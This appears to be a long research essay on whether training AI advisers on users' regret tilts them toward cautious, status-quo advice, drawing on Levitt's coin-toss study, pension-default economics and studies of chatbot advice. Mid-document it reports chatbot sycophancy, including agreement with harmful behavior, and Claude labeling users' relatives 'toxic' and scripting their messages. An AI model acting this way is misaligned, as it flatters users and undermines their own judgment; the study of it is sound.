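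Small changes in presentation can alter the results of such tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They reproduced its results for a small Llama 2 model, including a preference for swerving over continuing straight. When they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, because it now almost always picked (B) or gave no valid answer.

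Oh and Demberg did not test the dilemmas that Cheung, Maier and Lieder used. Their result gives good reason to distrust any exact percentage from a single question format, but it weakens the general finding less, because that finding held across several models, sets of dilemmas and ways of asking. Most of these dilemmas are about right and wrong, which is a larger problem for predicting an adviser's behavior. People prefer omission more strongly in moral judgments than in decisions. The same could be true of models, so an assistant that won't intervene to end a deer's suffering might still tell an accountant to change jobs.

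### Safe choices with money

Financial choices test more directly whether models prefer low-variance options. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 models whether they were risk averse and how much of $10 they would put into an asset equally likely to double the investment or lose it. The answers varied widely but were cautious overall.

The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, to be harmless, helpful and honest. Most of its answers were risk neutral before this training, and 98% were risk averse afterwards. The model also invested less. Instructing it to seek risk did not easily undo the change.

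Caution costs nothing in the $10 question, since the gamble breaks even on average. It could cost more in another test, where the models divided money between a fund of large American companies and ten-year US government bonds. The trained versions were again more conservative. In a third test, the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and predicted how much the companies would invest. Training for just one of the three qualities improved the forecasts, but the model trained for all three predicted almost no change for any company, with an average score of 0.001 compared with 0.124 before training.

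Like the comparison of Llama versions, this experiment suggests that training a model to behave well can make it cautious, but both experiments used models that are now old. By contrast, *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) found that two other models, Llama and OLMo, took far more risk than standard accounts of human preferences would predict. How much risk a model takes seems to depend heavily on the model and the task, so the 2024 result is weak evidence about current assistants.

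Stanford's business school describes research in which people wrote prompts asking AI models for help with money. Only 6% of them mentioned liquidity, meaning how quickly they could get at their money, but 83% of the answers did. Only 20% asked about saving, but the answers consistently recommended safe options such as high-yield savings accounts and government bonds. When the researchers simulated people following the advice throughout their lives, most of those over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the people who wrote the prompts had less than $10,000 saved.

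In this case, the caution may come from the models' pretraining data. De Silva, quoted in the article, finds the bias toward saving unsurprising given the texts the models will have learned from. Conventional financial advice is to save more, and a model trained on that advice will repeat it.

AI financial advice can also increase risk by favoring the default of doing nothing. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, Taha Choukhmane found that AI advice would bring people closer to what standard economic models recommend, but that it lets portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them. If an investor holds $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds and the shares double, shares will make up 75% of her portfolio instead of 60% unless she rebalances. For retirees, the same advice is cautious in the ordinary sense, because it has them draw down their savings too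 slowly.

The University of Bath's *Why mental health advice often adds to your to-do list* (2025) describes research that found both people and chatbots are far more likely to suggest adding something, such as yoga or a journal, than giving something up. Such advice favors action, but it is also conventional and low-risk. For example, someone whose job is making her miserable might get five suggestions for coping with it without being advised to consider leaving.

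None of these studies counts how often assistants tell people to keep a job or a partner. Lee and colleagues' method would suit the question well. A researcher could describe the same two jobs twice, changing which one the user currently holds, and see whether the assistant's recommendation changes too.

### Encouraging what the user already wants

Most of these tests don't indicate which answer the person asking wants, but real users usually do. Someone who writes "I can't take another month in this office" has shown which answer she wants, and a sycophantic assistant will give her that answer.

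In March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* that chatbots tend to be sycophantic when people ask for personal advice. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) notes that the chatbots tended to go along even with users who described harmful or illegal behavior. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized models affect people over time, cites work by Cheng's group that found advice from several AI models more sycophantic than advice from ordinary people online.

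Sycophancy makes an assistant's advice as cautious or bold as its users are. The assistant will tell an accountant who longs to leave that the start-up sounds exciting, and one who dreads the change that security matters. Sycophancy and a preference for inaction both lead it to advise the reluctant accountant to stay. They conflict for the eager one, and sycophancy may well have the stronger effect. Tests that leave out the user's wishes may therefore exaggerate how cautious assistants are with people who want a change.

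Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, although friction can be good for a relationship. A sycophantic assistant could help a user avoid it by agreeing that she should say nothing to her partner or that she should leave him. Cheng's team has found ways to make models less sycophantic. Even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. It may also make the model more cautious, depending on what the user proposed.

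Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found that the assistant sometimes strongly encouraged users to act. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user valued. In others, it wrote out full romantic messages, including emojis, and gave instructions such as to wait three to four hours before replying. Users appeared to send these messages with few changes and immediately returned for the next one.

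Sharma and colleagues found that the most common severe problem, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher when the subject was relationships or lifestyle. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of users submitting ratings may have changed.

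Results from Sharma and colleagues also suggest how training could encourage assistants to undermine users' judgment. They tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the answer more likely to undermine a user's judgment higher. Training on users' reports of regret would discourage this, since many users regretted sending messages that Claude had written. Some of the caution that results from such training could improve an assistant that starts out too eager to please.

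### Company policies on personal decisions

Companies can also limit how far their assistants push users either way. In a blog post dated August 4, 2025 (according to Vice's *ChatGPT Will Now Send You a Wellness Check*), OpenAI gave the example of a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend. It wrote that ChatGPT should help her think it through, by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give her an answer. It promised to introduce this behavior for high-stakes personal decisions. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since, so the post is better evidence of what the company intended in 2025 than of how ChatGPT behaves now.

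A policy of not answering can unintentionally favor the default. If the user closes the chat undecided, she remains with her boyfriend. But a good list of questions could show her that she has already decided to leave. The policy's effect depends on how many users need a push and how many only need to think, and OpenAI's statement contains no figures on this.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes a different standard. Forethought, which researches how advanced AI could change society, calls the proposal exploratory and very tentative. Under the draft, an assistant should act as an adviser and leave the decision to the user, but recommend an option if she asks and it knows enough about her situation. It should disagree openly when it thinks she is wrong. It should also point out options she has missed and biases that anyone in her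 position might have, such as momentum that makes one option feel harder than it should.

One of Forethought's examples involves a product manager at a bank who is eager to do something else, perhaps start a company. In the model answer, the assistant lists founding a company, joining a young start-up and consulting part-time as options, then asks why he wants a change. When he says that his work is monotonous and he wants more meaning, the assistant warns him not to assume that starting a company would fix this, since many founders find their work monotonous too. The assistant doesn't push him to leave or defend his current job.

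The draft suggests that an assistant deciding whether to challenge a user's framing of a question should ask, "would the user thank you for this reframe, either now or in hindsight?" This is close to asking whether the user would regret the conversation, but it concerns the quality of the help, not how the user's choice turned out. An assistant could pass the test just as well by questioning a user's plan to stay as a plan to leave.

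Some of the draft's other suggestions could slow people down. It has the assistant ask whether a user should decide quickly, alone, or with the information she has. These are sensible questions before a large decision, but the start-up's offer may expire while the accountant gathers more information, and she would then stay in her current job by default.

Forethought put its scenarios to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found that their main fault was a tendency to accept the question as posed. They often launched into a detailed analysis before they knew enough to be useful. Much of the outcome therefore depends on the user's wording. The same worker will get tips on coping if she asks how to survive another year in her job, and a resignation letter if she asks how to resign.

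### How many people follow the advice

Whether AI advisers lean toward or away from caution matters only if people act on their advice. Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial in which a control group talked about hobbies instead of a personal problem. The Japanese technology writer 山下 (2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* that the latest version of the trial covers 6,474 adults and adds Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Pro to the original GPT-4o.

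Between 75% and 79% of those who discussed a problem later said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the control group. Even when the advice could have serious consequences, more than 65% said they had followed it. In the earlier version, people followed advice about careers less often (65%) than advice about health (73%).

These figures are self-reported, and the high rate in the control group suggests that many people will say they followed almost any suggestion. They also don't show whether the advice changed a decision or confirmed one. Suppose an adviser becomes more cautious and tells 30 more of every 100 accountants to stay. If 65% follow career advice, at most about 20 of them would stay because of the change, and fewer if some would have stayed anyway. Advice to stay may also be easier to follow than advice to leave, because staying takes no effort.

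Giving the model personal details made people slightly more likely to follow its advice, by about 4 percentage points in the earlier version. Its reasons matter too. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. If the same holds for personal decisions, a cautious adviser has an advantage, since there is usually a reasonable argument for keeping a secure job. But an adviser with good reasons for a bolder choice could be just as persuasive.

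The larger trial again found no lasting difference in well-being. 山下 reports that people who discussed a problem felt worse immediately afterwards than people who chatted about hobbies, but the gap closed within two to three weeks. People who followed advice about their problem reported feeling better, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. A few weeks is long enough to notice the effect of sleeping more or calling a friend, but too short to tell whether someone who stayed in her job on an AI's advice should have left.

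## Whether cautious advice leaves users worse off

An adviser can lean toward caution without harming anyone. If people quit jobs and end relationships too readily on their own, an adviser that held them back would help them. The argument against regret training relies on the opposite assumption (premise 4), so its strength depends largely on whether people facing large decisions are already too cautious.

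Evidence on this is scarce because researchers can't make people take major decisions such as quitting a job. Most experiments on decisions use small or imaginary stakes, and *An investigation of big life decisions* argues that such choices may not be good models of real ones, since a laboratory can't reproduce the consequences. One economist addressed this problem by finding people who were willing to let a coin toss settle a real decision.

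### A coin toss for people who couldn't decide

In 2013, Steven Levitt opened a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant keeping things as they were. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports on 22,511 usable tosses. Levitt classed ten of the questions as important, with help from raters who took no part in the experiment. The most common of these were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses), break up with a partner (1,686) and go back to school (1,203). He surveyed participants two and six months after the toss.

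Participants could ignore the coin, and many did. On important questions, those who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those who got tails.

People who made an important change were happier at both surveys than people who didn't, but they may have had better options to begin with. Comparing people by the result of their coin toss avoids this problem, because only chance determined who got heads. Six months later, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale than the tails group. If the toss affected happiness only by affecting what people did, the whole difference must come from the roughly 11 in 100 people whose decisions it changed, or about 2.2 points each.

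| Effect of making an important change | Simple comparison | Estimate using the toss | Range of plausible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness after two months (out of 10) | +0.8 | +0.6 | −0.4 to 1.5 |
| Happiness after six months (out of 10) | +1.0 | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Believes the decision was correct, after two months (0 to 1) | +0.15 | +0.46 | 0.29 to 0.62 |
| Would decide the same way again, after two months (0 to 1) | +0.03 | +0.29 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

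The effect on happiness was not statistically significant at two months, but it was large at six. Less important changes, such as going on a diet or dyeing one's hair, had no clear effect on happiness in either survey. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. If both options had been about equally good for these people, as they seemed to think, changing should have made no difference on average.

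The last two rows of the table weaken a different part of the argument, the claim that training on regret would make an adviser cautious with undecided people. Asking whether someone would decide the same way again is close to asking about regret, and after two months the people who had changed something gave more contented answers. An adviser trained on these answers would have learned to recommend change. The experiment still supports the claim that caution harms undecided people.

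There are reasons not to rely too heavily on those two rows. Quitting smoking was the only important change that had a significant effect by itself on whether people would make the same decision again, and few people regret trying to quit. Levitt also notes that someone who has made a difficult change may avoid regret by convincing herself that it was right. He couldn't check this because he asked friends and relatives how happy the participants were, but not whether the decision had been good.

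People's ratings of their decisions were also only weakly related to their happiness. Across all decisions, whether people said they would decide the same way again correlated at only 0.10 with happiness in the same survey and 0.03 with happiness four months later. A low correlation is unsurprising, since many things besides one decision affect happiness, and it was somewhat higher for important decisions. Still, a developer would learn very little about how users' lives were going from a question like this.

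### How far the result reaches

The World Economic Forum (2016) interpreted the experiment narrowly, concluding that if you are unhappy enough to end a relationship because of a coin toss, you should probably end it. Levitt drew a broader lesson in *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), where he recommends choosing change whenever you can't decide. The careers organization 80,000 Hours gives similar advice in *Randomised experiment* to people who are genuinely unsure whether to quit a job or break up.

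The narrow reading is safer. Most participants came through *Freakonomics* and related media, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. All of them were having trouble deciding, and the estimate applies only to those whom a coin could sway. They may have been unusually slow to leave bad situations. Levitt replies that, if so, changing should have made them much happier within two months, which it didn't. This isn't a strong reply, because he had given them two months to act, so some had probably only just changed jobs or moved out when the first survey arrived.

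Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 8,159 responses to the six-month survey, just over a third of the number of tosses, partly because the experiment ended before some people were due to receive it. Reports from friends and relatives suggest that people who had followed the coin were more likely to respond. Levitt estimates that this accounts for about 20% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at two months and 25% to 30% at six. He found no sign that happy people who got heads and unhappy people who got tails were especially likely to respond, which would have been the most damaging pattern of dropout.

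Happiness was self-reported, but friends and relatives reported much the same gap between people who had changed something and people who hadn't. Their reports were too few to check the estimate based on the coin toss.

That estimate is fragile because the coin changed so few decisions. Dividing a difference of 0.24 points by 11% multiplies any error about ninefold. If getting tails made people 0.1 points less happy, perhaps because they felt stuck, that would account for 0.9 of the 2.2 points. Estimates for single questions are even less precise. Quitting a job appeared to raise happiness by a hard-to-believe 5.2 points out of 10, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 9.7. For starting a business, the range was too wide to be useful.

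Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. Levitt doubts that he could get reliable answers from the same participants now that they know the study's purpose, so the effects after several years will probably remain unknown.

The people Levitt studied resemble an AI adviser's users more closely than the general public does. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job has usually not made up her mind. If Levitt is right that such people already tend to stay when they would be better off leaving, an adviser that tilts them toward staying makes that mistake more likely. I would put more weight on the direction of his result than on its size, and little on either for people who are content where they are.

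### When caution is right

Regret is painful, and that pain makes a person's life go worse. In the earlier example of two jobs, switching was worth 6 points more on average but brought 7.5 points more regret, because most people who stayed never learned what they had missed. Staying would be better for a user if each point of regret hurt her more than 0.8 times as much as losing a point of value. In this case, her ignorance counts in favor of staying because it spares her pain.

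For most people, 0.8 is probably too high. It would mean that someone who lost $1,000 through her own choice suffered almost as much from the regret as from being $1,000 poorer. Regret over missed chances can also arrive decades later, when no survey will record it. But some people brood for years over a mistake, and good advice for them would take this into account. An adviser aimed at welfare would weigh a user's regret against everything else she stood to gain or lose, while one trained only on regret would ignore the 6 points.

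When a choice can't be undone, waiting can be better than acting. Suppose selling the family home is equally likely to leave a couple 30 points better off or 20 points worse off. Selling now gains them 5 points on average. If waiting a year leaves them 2 points worse off but lets them learn which outcome to expect, they will sell only in the good case and gain 0.5 × 30 − 2 = 13 points on average. An adviser would therefore be right to recommend waiting.

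This reasoning holds only if the couple learn something by waiting and can still sell afterwards. The accountant's offer from the start-up will expire, and another year in her old job may teach her little about the new one. If her firm would take her back, she could learn more by leaving.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Brown, Farrell and Weisbenner (2015), in *Decision-Making Approaches and the Propensity to Default*, surveyed more than 6,000 members of the retirement system for public universities in Illinois. New employees have six months to choose one of three pension plans. Those who don't choose get a traditional pension, and nobody can change plans later. About 27% of respondents had ended up in their plan by not choosing, and they were 21 percentage points less likely than others to say they would pick the same plan again. The gap remained when the comparison included only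 people who had actively chosen the traditional pension.

Here too, people seem to regret inaction more than action. This isn't a fair test of the action effect, though, because people who chose the traditional pension presumably had reasons to think it suited them. People who tended to procrastinate were more likely to miss the deadline and to want a different plan later. An adviser that favored the default would have served them badly, and they could not have corrected the mistake.

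The effect of cautious advice also depends on how much money the user has. After losing $5,000, a well-paid accountant might have to skip a vacation, while someone without savings might lose her apartment. The second person has good reason to take a low-variance option even if it pays less on average. Levitt's results offer weak support for this. Across all decisions, making a change appeared to raise happiness after six months by 0.73 points among people with incomes above $50,000 and by 0.24 points among people with lower incomes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

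An adviser that aimed at users' welfare would also be cautious in all these cases. But it would not recommend staying merely because people who stay seldom find out what they missed, or because they find inaction easier to excuse. Regret training adds caution for these two reasons, and any harm it does comes from that added caution.

### Defaults and inertia

A default can also carry information. If an employer's experts have picked a cheap, diversified fund for the company pension, an employee who knows nothing about investing will probably do well to keep it. Carroll, Choi and colleagues argue in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009) that defaults work best when most people need the same thing, or when whoever sets the default knows more than the people who receive it. Defaults work less well when people have different needs and know what those needs are.

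The accountant's default is to stay in her job, and nobody set that default for her benefit. She chose the job and has not left, which is some evidence that it suits her. But she may have chosen it ten years ago, and she now knows more about it than any adviser does.

Economists have studied pension defaults because so many people never change them. Carroll and colleagues examined a large American financial company that, until November 1997, required new employees to state within 30 days whether they wanted to join its 401(k), a retirement account funded from their salaries. The company then switched to a telephone system, and new employees who did nothing stayed out of the plan. Initial enrollment was 28 percentage points higher under the earlier requirement than under the telephone system, because employees had to make a decision. They also chose savings rates at the start that later employees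 took up to 30 months to reach.

Most of the later employees who delayed therefore wanted to save but hadn't gotten around to it. In Carroll and colleagues' model of such delays, a moderately bad default can do more harm than a terrible one, because a terrible one prompts people to act. People may stay too long in a dull but bearable job for the same reason, and an adviser that makes the job feel more acceptable could keep them there longer.

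Inertia isn't always a mistake. Suppose an employee would gain $500 by changing her pension contribution but acts as though the change would cost her $2,000, so she leaves it alone. Forcing her to choose makes her $1,500 worse off if the $2,000 reflects real time and trouble, but $500 better off if she has merely never thought about her pension. She breaks even if a quarter of the apparent cost is real.

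Goldin and Reck (2020) prove in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* that forcing people to choose can be the best or the worst policy available to a planner, depending on how much of the apparent cost is real. At the company they studied, the company should make everyone choose if less than 8% of that cost (about $160 for the median employee) is real. Above that threshold, it should set the default that the fewest people would reject. Forcing employees to choose becomes less attractive if they also choose badly.

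People's behavior doesn't reveal the share, since an employee who dreads the paperwork and one who has forgotten about it both do nothing. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, were more optimistic. They compared several explanations of inertia, including procrastination, inattention and the real cost of opting out, and found that the case for certain defaults held up reasonably well across them. Goldin and Reck agree that the best default is often stable when the planner has to set one, but disagree with them over whether to have a default at all.

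An AI adviser changes this calculation because, as in the earlier example of the health plans, it takes over much of the work of comparing options. It should still count the real drawbacks that remain, such as a longer commute or leaving colleagues she likes. It should give much less weight to a reluctance that would disappear within a week of the move. An adviser trained on regret can't easily distinguish the two, because both can make a user who switched wish she hadn't.

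### Small bets that add up

People sometimes consult an adviser about one major decision, but they also ask about many small ones, such as whether to try a new supplier or apply for a grant. Suppose each of these is a bet that gains 12 points or loses 10, at even odds. Refusing a single bet avoids a 50% chance of a loss and gives up only 1 point on average, but those forgone points add up if the user refuses every such bet.

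| Number of independent bets | Average total gain | Chance of losing overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

If each bet offers an even chance of winning 12 points or losing 10, someone who takes 100 bets will lose about 50 of them, but she comes out behind overall only if she wins 45 or fewer. An adviser scored on each decision separately gets no credit for that total. Taking a bet produces 5 points of formal regret on average and refusing it produces 6, so the adviser would score better by recommending the bet if users reported all their regret. But if users learn the results of fewer than five in six of the bets they refuse, refusing produces less reported regret. The adviser would then recommend refusing all 100, and its users would give up 100 points on average to avoid about 50 disappointments.

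The reasoning fails if one loss can prevent a person from taking the remaining bets. Someone who starts with 10 points and can't borrow has an even chance of losing everything on the first bet. Within three bets, the chance that she can no longer cover a loss is five in eight. The favorable odds over 100 bets don't help her, so an adviser should tell her to decline until she has more to spare.

The bets must also be independent. If all 100 depend on whether house prices rise this year, the chance of an overall loss stays at 50%, and the loss is 1,000 points instead of 10. Some decisions also come only once. The accountant won't receive 100 offers from start-ups, so she can't count on other offers to make up for a failure. She can still treat this one as one of many different risks she'll take in her life, but only if she could still take the others after a failure.

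The worst possible loss also grows with each bet, so a longer series isn't safer in every sense. Someone who would refuse the hundredth bet however the first 99 had turned out should plan on only 99. If she would also refuse the ninety-ninth however the first 98 had turned out, she should plan on 98, and so on until she takes none. The case for accepting the series is therefore strongest for people who could comfortably afford each loss and refuse a bet only because they would regret choosing it if they lost.

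### One adviser for millions of people

For a developer, even one-off decisions repeat across users. If a million users each take the bet once, they gain about a million points in total, but roughly half a million of them lose 10 points each. The developer can't simply treat its users as one person placing a million bets, because the winners' gains don't compensate the losers. Whether the total gain justifies the advice depends on how badly the losses hurt.

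Giving everyone the same advice can also leave some people worse off. Carroll and colleagues point out that a single savings rate can't suit both young single parents who are short of cash and older employees who need to save quickly. *Incorporating heterogeneity into default rules for retirement plan selection* describes an employer that varied its default by age. Among employees who made no choice, those under 45 moved to the employer's defined contribution plan, in which each member builds up an investment account, while those 45 or older kept their traditional pension. The default raised enrollment in whichever plan it favored by 60 percentage points. Simulations suggested that varying the default by age could serve employees substantially better than a single default.

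A chatbot that knows a user's age, savings and family can tailor its advice much more finely than that. The tilt that comes from missing feedback would be harder to adjust for each user, because it affects everyone whose alternatives are hard to observe, including people with ample savings and nothing to lose by trying something new.

Cautious advice could also keep people from discovering better ways to live and work. Suppose 10,000 users could try a new kind of career. There is a 10% chance that it would make everyone who tries it 20 points better off, and a 90% chance that it would make them all 5 points worse off. Those who try it first lose an average of 2.5 points each, but if everyone avoids it, nobody learns whether it works. If 50 people try it and the others copy them only when it works, the 50 lose a total of 125 points on average, while the others gain 19,900.

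An adviser designed only to serve each user's own welfare would also lose such discoveries, because it would tell all 10,000 to play safe. Regret training would make the loss worse by discouraging experiments that are good bets even for the people who go first. The adviser would also get less information, because fewer users would try the unusual option and report how it went. It could hardly justify talking 50 people into a bad bet for everybody else's benefit unless it told them so and they agreed.

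No one knows how large these effects would be. People also get advice from friends and other chatbots, and some will make unusual choices whatever anyone tells them. A bold adviser could also reduce variety by sending many people into the same fashionable career.

### Three views of welfare

Whether cautious advice leaves users worse off also depends on what makes a life go well. If welfare is happiness, Levitt's six-month result is the most direct evidence against caution with undecided people. On this view, the pain of regret counts as a harm, and a missed opportunity is harmful only to the extent that it would have made the person happier.

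If welfare is getting what one wants, a person can be worse off without feeling it. An accountant who wants above all to build something of her own is worse off in a secure job, even if she is cheerful there and never learns what became of the start-up. If she mainly wants security, she is better off staying, and cautious advice serves her, provided that the adviser didn't talk her into wanting security.

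A third view holds that certain things, such as achievement, knowledge and close relationships, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If achievement ranks high among these goods, an adviser that steers people away from difficult projects harms them even when they are grateful for it, and keeping them ignorant of what they missed harms them further. But this view could also favor a secure job for an accountant if starting a company would leave her no time for her children.

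## How to use regret as a signal without favouring the default

Regret reports can reveal bad advice, such as a chatbot's false claims about a television or a drafted message that the user soon wished she hadn't sent. A developer could keep that information and reduce the tilt toward the default in at least six ways.

| Change | Problem it addresses | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Survey users who did nothing as well as users who acted | Nobody hears about missed chances | Medical surveys |
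| Ask again after long delays | Early answers over-represent regret about acting | Medical surveys, and simulated outcomes for chatbots |
| Subtract the regret people typically report | People regret some choices more at equal loss | Medical researchers have estimated typical regret, but subtracting it from an AI's reward is only a proposal |
| Randomize advice | People who switch differ from people who stay | A coin toss, and AI trials that varied other features of the advice |
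| Calculate formal regret | Feelings and survey answers distort the reward | Benchmarks and simulations |
| Use regret only as an alarm or a limit | Low regret becomes the goal | Regret as a sign of harm in chat logs, and a limit in one simulation |

### Surveying people who did nothing

A developer can choose which users to survey at the time they ask for advice, before anyone knows what they will do. Users who keep the default then receive the same questions as those who act.

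Medical researchers already work this way. Many men with early prostate cancer choose active surveillance, which means having regular tests and postponing treatment. *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis* describes Wallis and colleagues' American study of 2,072 men who had chosen surveillance, surgery or radiotherapy. Five years later, 279 (13%) reported regret.

Some people will not reply, and their silence is evidence about how much regret they feel. *PUID* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, notes that whether people rate an item often depends on how much they liked it. Suppose 1,000 users stay in their jobs, of whom 200 have 20 points of regret and 800 have none. The true average is 4 points. If 10% of the regretful users and 50% of the others reply, the average among the replies is just under 1 point.

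The developer could correct this by counting each regretful reply ten times and every other reply twice. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*, Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025) tested a related correction that uses both the chance that the system makes a given recommendation and the chance that it receives the user's feedback. The correction outperformed other methods even when the feedback was more heavily biased.

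Such corrections need the response rates, which the developer doesn't know because it can't see how much regret the users who don't respond feel. It could follow up with a random sample of them, at some expense. *The Association Between Financial Toxicity and Treatment Regret* reports that the CEASAR study of prostate cancer mailed men five surveys over five years and followed up with phone calls, postcards and repeat mailings. Chatbot users might find that much follow-up intrusive.

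Even if every user responded, many of those who stay would never learn what they missed. The developer could tell them how similar people had fared in similar jobs. Their answers would then be closer to their formal regret, but some would feel regret they would otherwise have avoided, so users should be free to decline this information.

### Asking again after years

Suppose leaving her job brings the accountant 8 points of regret in the first year and 2 in each of the next 19, while staying brings 3 points every year. A survey after one year favors staying, by 3 points to 8. Over the 20 years, leaving brings 46 points in total and staying brings 60.

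Surveys taken long after a decision miss some of the people who made it, and those people are not a random sample. *Prevalence and determinants of decision regret in long-term prostate cancer survivors* covers 3,408 men from a German database who answered an average of 16.5 years after surgery, when their average age was 79. Of these men, 10.9% regretted choosing surgery. Any man who had died because he chose the wrong treatment was missing from the results. Even in medicine, such long follow-ups are unusual. *Decision regret in men living with and beyond nonmetastatic prostate cancer* cites reviews that criticized earlier studies for when they asked about regret and for comparing only one or two treatments.

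An AI developer could simulate the delay, as *RLHS* did, though *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulated outcome may not capture a process with many stages. Most careers have many stages. A developer could also follow a small panel of users for many years, measure how their regret about acting and about not acting changes, and use those changes to adjust everyone else's early answers. This proposal would fail if the next generation's regrets changed differently over time.

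The developer must also decide how much each year counts. In the example, counting every year equally favored leaving, but someone who thinks a year of sharp regret is worse than two decades of mild wistfulness could reasonably disagree.

### Subtracting typical regret

If people regret switching more than staying when the loss is the same, a developer could estimate the regret people typically report after each kind of choice and outcome, and reward the adviser only for doing better than that estimate. *Decision regret after external beam radiotherapy and high dose-rate brachytherapy boost* provides this kind of baseline. In it, 108 men who had received this combination of radiotherapy for prostate cancer reported an average regret of 11 on a scale from 0 to 100. An adviser whose user reported 20 after the same treatment would lose 9 points instead of 20. A full baseline would also account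 for how well the treatment had worked.

This removes the action effect, but it also removes the adviser's incentive to recommend the better option. Among people who switched and found that the new job didn't suit them, average regret minus typical regret is zero, and the same is true of every other combination of choice and outcome.

The remaining differences in regret, between people who made the same choice with the same result, can still indicate something about how well the adviser helped them decide. Reb and Connolly found more regret after careless decisions than after careful ones, and in the radiotherapy study, men who had been less involved in the decision tended to report more regret. But the adviser could also score well by reassuring people afterwards, so the developer would need another measure to teach it which option to recommend.

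A milder correction keeps the loss and adjusts only for the extra regret that comes from acting. If people regret a bad outcome 1.6 times as much after switching as after staying, the developer divides the regret they report after switching by 1.6. But if the developer has misjudged its users and they regret both equally, this correction makes the adviser rash. Even with complete feedback, it would recommend the new job at a 38% chance that it suited them, when the right threshold is 50%.

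Choosing what goes into the baseline is also hard. The German men with depressive symptoms had more than twice the odds of regretting surgery. An adviser with many depressed users would look worse than it was unless the developer adjusted for their depression. But if a bad decision made someone depressed, that adjustment would hide the harm.

In *Association of Patient Comorbidities With Treatment Regret*, Mali, Cao and colleagues (2025) adjusted for patients' post-treatment symptoms to isolate the effect of other illnesses on regret. A developer who did the same would excuse advice that led to those symptoms. Apart from the outcome itself, the baseline should use only what was true before the user decided.

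Typical regret is also hard to estimate. *Decision regret after prostate biopsy for prostate cancer diagnosis* cites one study in which 4% of men regretted prostate surgery and another in which 31% did. If the developer estimates the baseline from its own users, the regret caused by consistently bad advice will look typical. People who never used the adviser would be a better comparison group.

### Randomizing advice

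People who switch jobs usually had better offers than people who stay, so a developer can't learn much about the advice by comparing the two groups. The developer could instead find users for whom the options look about equally good, ask for their consent, and randomly choose which option the adviser recommends to each. It would then compare everyone who was told to switch with everyone who was told to stay, whatever they went on to do.

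Levitt's coin toss is the model for this design. He required consent, and if people were already very likely or very unlikely to make a change, his website told them that they seemed to have made up their minds.

The difficulty is size. Suppose switching raises well-being by one standard deviation, but the advice changes the decisions of only 12 in 100 people. The groups then differ by 0.12 standard deviations on average. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

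n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. With d at 0.12, each group needs about 1,090 people.

| Share of people whose decision the advice changes | People per group if switching is worth 1 standard deviation | If it is worth 0.5 |
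|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,090 | 4,360 |
| 7% | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| 3% | 17,400 | 69,800 |

Halving the share of people who follow the advice quadruples the number of people the trial needs, as the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* explains. The trial can be smaller if the people who follow the advice are those who gain most from it, but this reduces its size little when only a few people follow it.

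The lower rows of the table may be the realistic ones. Levitt's coin changed only 6 or 7 in 100 decisions about quitting a job. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice detectably changed how much people chose to give. With roughly 140 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, which would take a larger trial to detect.

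Dropout increases the number of participants needed. To end with 1,090 people, each group must start with about 1,150 if 95% answer the final survey, as in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, or about 3,000 if 36% do, as in Levitt's experiment after six months. Luettgau and colleagues came close to the design proposed here. They randomly varied whether GPT-4o had a safety-oriented prompt, whether it gave actionable advice and whether it was given personal details, but they didn't have it recommend opposite choices.

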